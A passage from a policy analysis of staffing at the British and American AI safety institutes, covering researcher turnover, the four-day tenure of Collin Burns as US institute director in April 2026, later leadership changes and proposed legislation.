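A lab that hires from an institute can get someone who has tested models from outside and knows which documents and transcripts investigators will ask for, which made Korbak a sensible choice as METR's contact. The same background may make a person more willing to share information than the company wants. If colleagues conclude that they can lose their jobs for working closely with evaluators, OpenAI will benefit less from the next person it hires from UK AISI.

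### Turnover

Turnover figures for the institutes are hard to find. In November 2026 the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* mentioned departures from the American institute without giving a number. The institute's leadership has changed often. After Kelly left, the Trump administration hired and fired a director within days in April 2026. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been acting director since.

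For Britain, known careers give a rough idea of how quickly researchers left. At least three of the six UK AISI researchers who wrote the July 2025 paper (Irving, Korbak and Wang) had left by autumn 2026. Another of the six, Joseph Bloom, was leading the institute's Model Transparency team according to an AISI advert from summer 2026. Losing half the group in about 15 months is fast, but the group is tiny, and its members were experts in a subject that labs and donors were eager to pay for. The rate for all of the institute's 100-plus technical staff could be much lower.

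Of the six senior technical people Ian Hogarth announced in 2023 and 2024, Chris Summerfield may be the only one still working full-time at UK AISI. None of the six seems to have joined a frontier lab after leaving. So far, more known researchers have left UK AISI for Irving's well-funded new nonprofit than for the labs, though concern about the revolving door has focused on companies. At least two colleagues founded the nonprofit with him, and others followed.

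Even modest turnover creates a lot of work for an employer of this size. A team of 100 has to replace about 50 people a year if technical staff stay for two years on average, and about 25 if they stay for four. Each newcomer may also need vetting and time to learn how the institute's tests work.

An institute loses less when a researcher leaves if it has written down its methods. UK AISI has published its testing software, its advice on getting the best performance out of a model and its templates for safety cases, so a successor can learn much of its method from them. The American institute has released much less, and its staff may have to rely more on what remaining colleagues remember.

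A lab that hires from an institute may also learn what the institute tests for. This can happen without bad faith, because a researcher who has spent two years writing questions about hacking will remember which kinds were hardest for models. The institute can spend time writing new questions after the researcher leaves, but it can't as easily replace its whole approach to testing.

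## The removal of Collin Burns in 2026 and US hiring

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct the American institute, then called CAISI. He had also helped write MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that labs long used to compare language models, so he had experience testing models as well as building them. He was removed within days, apparently because he had worked at Anthropic.

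### Four days in April

Burns started work on Monday 20 April, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The White House pushed him out that Thursday, and he was asked to resign that afternoon. Unnamed sources told the Post that officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, and one said that some senior White House figures had not known in advance that he had been selected.

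The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, published a different account that Thursday. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, wrote that the department had picked Burns but then selected Chris Fall while Burns was still "in the onboarding process", so by this account Burns never took up the post. The article originally said that he would leave CAISI, and a note at the end records the change. The Daily Signal repeated the onboarding account in July.

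The two accounts agree more than they seem to, because Burns could have started on Monday and still been onboarding on Thursday. New federal employees spend much of their first week on forms and ethics disclosures. The accounts differ mainly on who made the decision. The Post's sources blamed the White House, while the Daily Signal's sources described a change of mind at the Commerce Department.

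The Post's version seems more likely, because the department had only just chosen Burns and there is no public sign that it had since found fault with him. Transformer also wrote that the White House had stepped in, and attributed the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, though it may have been relying on the Post.

The department gave a very general reason for removing Burns. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. A spokesman praised Fall's "scientific leadership" and didn't mention Anthropic.

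The dispute behind this began when the Pentagon insisted on using Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and the company wanted assurances that they would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or the surveillance of Americans. In February, President Trump posted that his administration "will not do business with them again!", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sought to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company challenged in two federal courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Chief of Staff Meets with Anthropic CEO*.

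### What Burns gave up

The public claim that Burns gave up valuable Anthropic shares and moved for the job comes from Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration. According to Slashdot, Ball also posted that Burns's country had rewarded him "with a punch in the face", and called the decision "A dumb but predictable own goal." Burns doesn't seem to have confirmed the details.

Ball's claim could mean that Burns sold shares he already owned or that he forfeited unvested ones, which would have cost him far more. Either way, he probably couldn't undo the loss a week later. Four days' work at $197,200 a year, the cap on most NIST salaries, pays about $3,000.

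### The directors who followed

| Director | Background | In post | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collin Burns | OpenAI, Anthropic | 20–23 April 2026, by the Post's account | The White House pushed him out |
| Chris Fall | Government science; ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term | Late April to July 2026 | Resigned |
| Arvind Raman (acting) | Dean of engineering at Purdue University; director of NIST since 30 June | From July 2026 | Still acting in November |

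Fall's job involved a lot of contact with Anthropic. When the White House was deciding how to respond to the company's Mythos model, he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, according to Transformer. Burns would have known the company, and probably its models, far better than Fall did, but he might have had to miss such meetings. Federal ethics rules generally keep officials out of specific matters involving a company they left within the past year, unless their agency authorises it.

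Fall resigned on 20 July. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. The department's April statement had introduced Fall as "the next Director" without mentioning a time limit. The department also expected to announce a permanent successor "in the coming weeks". Sixteen weeks later, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the institute still had no permanent leader, and no appointment seems to have followed by December.

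### The move towards the White House

The White House's control of the institute has grown since the Burns case. The October plan would move three senior officials to the White House to work under Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that a senior Commerce official said that six months before the plan, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the institute. That puts the invitation around April, when Burns was removed, though it is unclear which came first.

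A White House official justified the October plan by citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Burns's selection may have been one of these problems, if senior White House figures really didn't know about it. Three people would be about a tenth of the institute's staff and probably most of its leadership.

In November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials, described a looser arrangement in which officials had "recently" been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while supporters thought being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

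The leadership changed again within weeks, when the administration announced on 19 November that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, would replace Cairncross. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a republished Wall Street Journal story, quotes a person familiar with the change as saying that Trump supported firing Cairncross because he lacked the credentials for the job. Cairncross had the right political background, whereas the person the White House removed in April was technically qualified but had worked for the wrong employer. A lab researcher considering a senior post would therefore need both technical credentials and a work history the White House accepted.

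### Has the case deterred lab researchers?

There is little evidence about whether Burns's removal affected hiring. The institute doesn't publish how many people apply or turn down offers, and nobody seems to have said publicly that they refused a job there because of it. The Associated Press gave no reasons for the departures it mentioned. Two of the institute's teams, including the one that assesses frontier models, weren't hiring in September, so a fall in interest from the labs might not have left vacancies unfilled.

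The long search for a permanent director could be a sign that Burns's removal deterred candidates, but it could also reflect uncertainty about the job. From October, candidates couldn't know whether they would run an office at NIST or report to the White House, and the administration may not have wanted to appoint anyone until it had decided which.

Applicants also had reasons to be wary before April 2026. Biden's officials had brought more than 200 AI experts into the federal government, and most were gone by April 2025, according to *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (Bennett, 2025). A researcher hired by Trump's officials might have felt safer than those hired under Biden, but Trump's officials also hired Burns, who was removed in less than a week.

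The possibility of dismissal makes a government job more expensive for someone with unvested shares. If a researcher gives up $1 million of shares to work at the institute for two years, each year costs her $500,000. If she sees a one-in-five chance that the White House will remove her in the first week, her expected service falls to 1.6 years and the cost rises to $625,000 a year. If she puts the chance at one in two, as someone from Anthropic might, the cost is $1 million a year.

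Researchers at other labs have less to fear for now, but companies can fall out of favour quickly. In September 2025 NIST was publicising its work with Anthropic, and five months later Trump promised never to do business with the company again. The White House at one point considered an executive order aimed at Anthropic, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Someone leaving OpenAI or xAI for a two-year term has to guess how the government will view that company by the end of it.

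The work may also have become less attractive. Researchers who care about publishing lost a reason to join when the institute stopped releasing its assessments in June. Meanwhile, the labs are promoting private evaluation firms, which offer similar work without the government's hiring rules. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology and civil rights nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies are also hiring their own evaluators, and potential recruits might reasonably wonder the same.

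The institute did not immediately collapse after Burns's removal. Paul Christiano was still leading AI safety in July, and Transformer reported that the institute continued its testing and research and that many people thought it had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Most of the existing staff had stayed through the upheaval of 2025, so they may be more tolerant of political risk than the people the institute still needs to attract.

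### Bills to make the institute permanent

The institute has no basis in law, but Congress has considered giving it one. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for making it a permanent unit of NIST, according to MeriTalk. In the last week of June, the House Science Committee took up the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the institute's existing duties into law and authorise $20 million for it. Some members wanted more, but a procedural rule stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

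Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a larger plan, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million, move the institute out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license the private organisations that audit AI companies. As of July they hadn't introduced the bill, and its provisions overriding state AI laws had put off most Democrats.

| | Annual funding | Staff it could pay at $197,200 each |
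|---|---|---|
| Regular budget in 2026 | $10 million | About 50 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | About 100 |
| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million | About 500 |

The staff numbers leave out benefits and computing. An authorisation is also only permission to spend, and Congress has to provide the money separately.

Transformer suggested that the stability of a legal basis might help the institute attract talent. It would probably reduce one risk, since a new administration couldn't close the institute simply by reorganising the department. But neither bill, as Transformer described it, would stop a White House from removing a director in his first week. Preventing that would require something like a fixed term, with dismissal only for misconduct or poor performance, and presidents usually resist such limits.

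Other members of the Science Committee have discussed moving the institute to the Department of Energy, War or State. The Energy Department has supercomputers and national security experience, so it might suit technical staff. A move to the Department of War, as the administration calls the Pentagon, would put the institute inside the department that had a dispute with Anthropic.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Any of these bills that hasn't passed by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

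### Is a past employer a fair reason for refusal?

There is a reasonable case for refusing someone like Burns the director's job. The director negotiates access with every lab and sees their unreleased models, and OpenAI or xAI might share less with someone who had just left a rival. Even after selling their shares, a director may still have friends at the old company or hope to return. The government was also in court against Anthropic. A director who had to stay out of matters involving Anthropic for a year would have missed the institute's most urgent work in 2026, which concerned Mythos. Presidents are also generally entitled to senior officials they trust.

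Suspicion of Anthropic's influence in government predated Burns. Three days before he started, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) described how Jason Matheny, a senior Biden adviser, had hired staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, which some people called a conflict of interest. Critics had made the same complaint about Christiano's links to effective altruism, but the small size of the field weakens both complaints.

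The argument against refusing to hire people who have worked at Anthropic is mainly about the number of candidates left. If a citizenship rule leaves 550 of every 1,000 lab researchers eligible, as the earlier estimate suggested, and a quarter of those have worked at Anthropic, excluding them leaves about 410, which is still plenty for a small team. The loss is much more serious for the top jobs, because few people have both trained frontier models and designed tests for them, and those people tend to have worked at more than one lab (Burns had worked at two).

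If the administration objected to Burns's industry connections, it didn't apply that standard consistently. Christiano had sat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board and had once lived with the company's chief executive, yet he kept his job. He remained an adviser after joining the OpenAI Foundation's board, a much closer tie than Burns's past job at an AI company. Trump's first AI czar, David Sacks, came from venture capital.

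Britain handled a similar conflict of interest differently. Ian Hogarth sold his Anthropic stake and kept his job. If an American recruit can sell shares and move house and still lose the job, the next candidate has less reason to do either before the White House approves the appointment.

The timing of the removal is the hardest part to defend. Burns's time at Anthropic was no secret, and officials who thought it disqualified him could have said so before he moved. Nimitz Tech's *Weekly 04-27-2026* (2026), a policy newsletter, listed a lack of internal vetting among the causes of his removal. If the government published a rule against hiring recent employees of companies it is in litigation with, lab researchers could plan around it and would not have to give up shares for a job they could not get.

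Refusing to hire people from AI labs is much harder to justify for technical posts below the director. A researcher who tests models for biological risk can stay out of tests of her former employer's models and still test other companies' models. In an institute of about 30 people, it would be inconvenient for colleagues to cover for her, but the institute would gain someone who knows how a frontier lab works.
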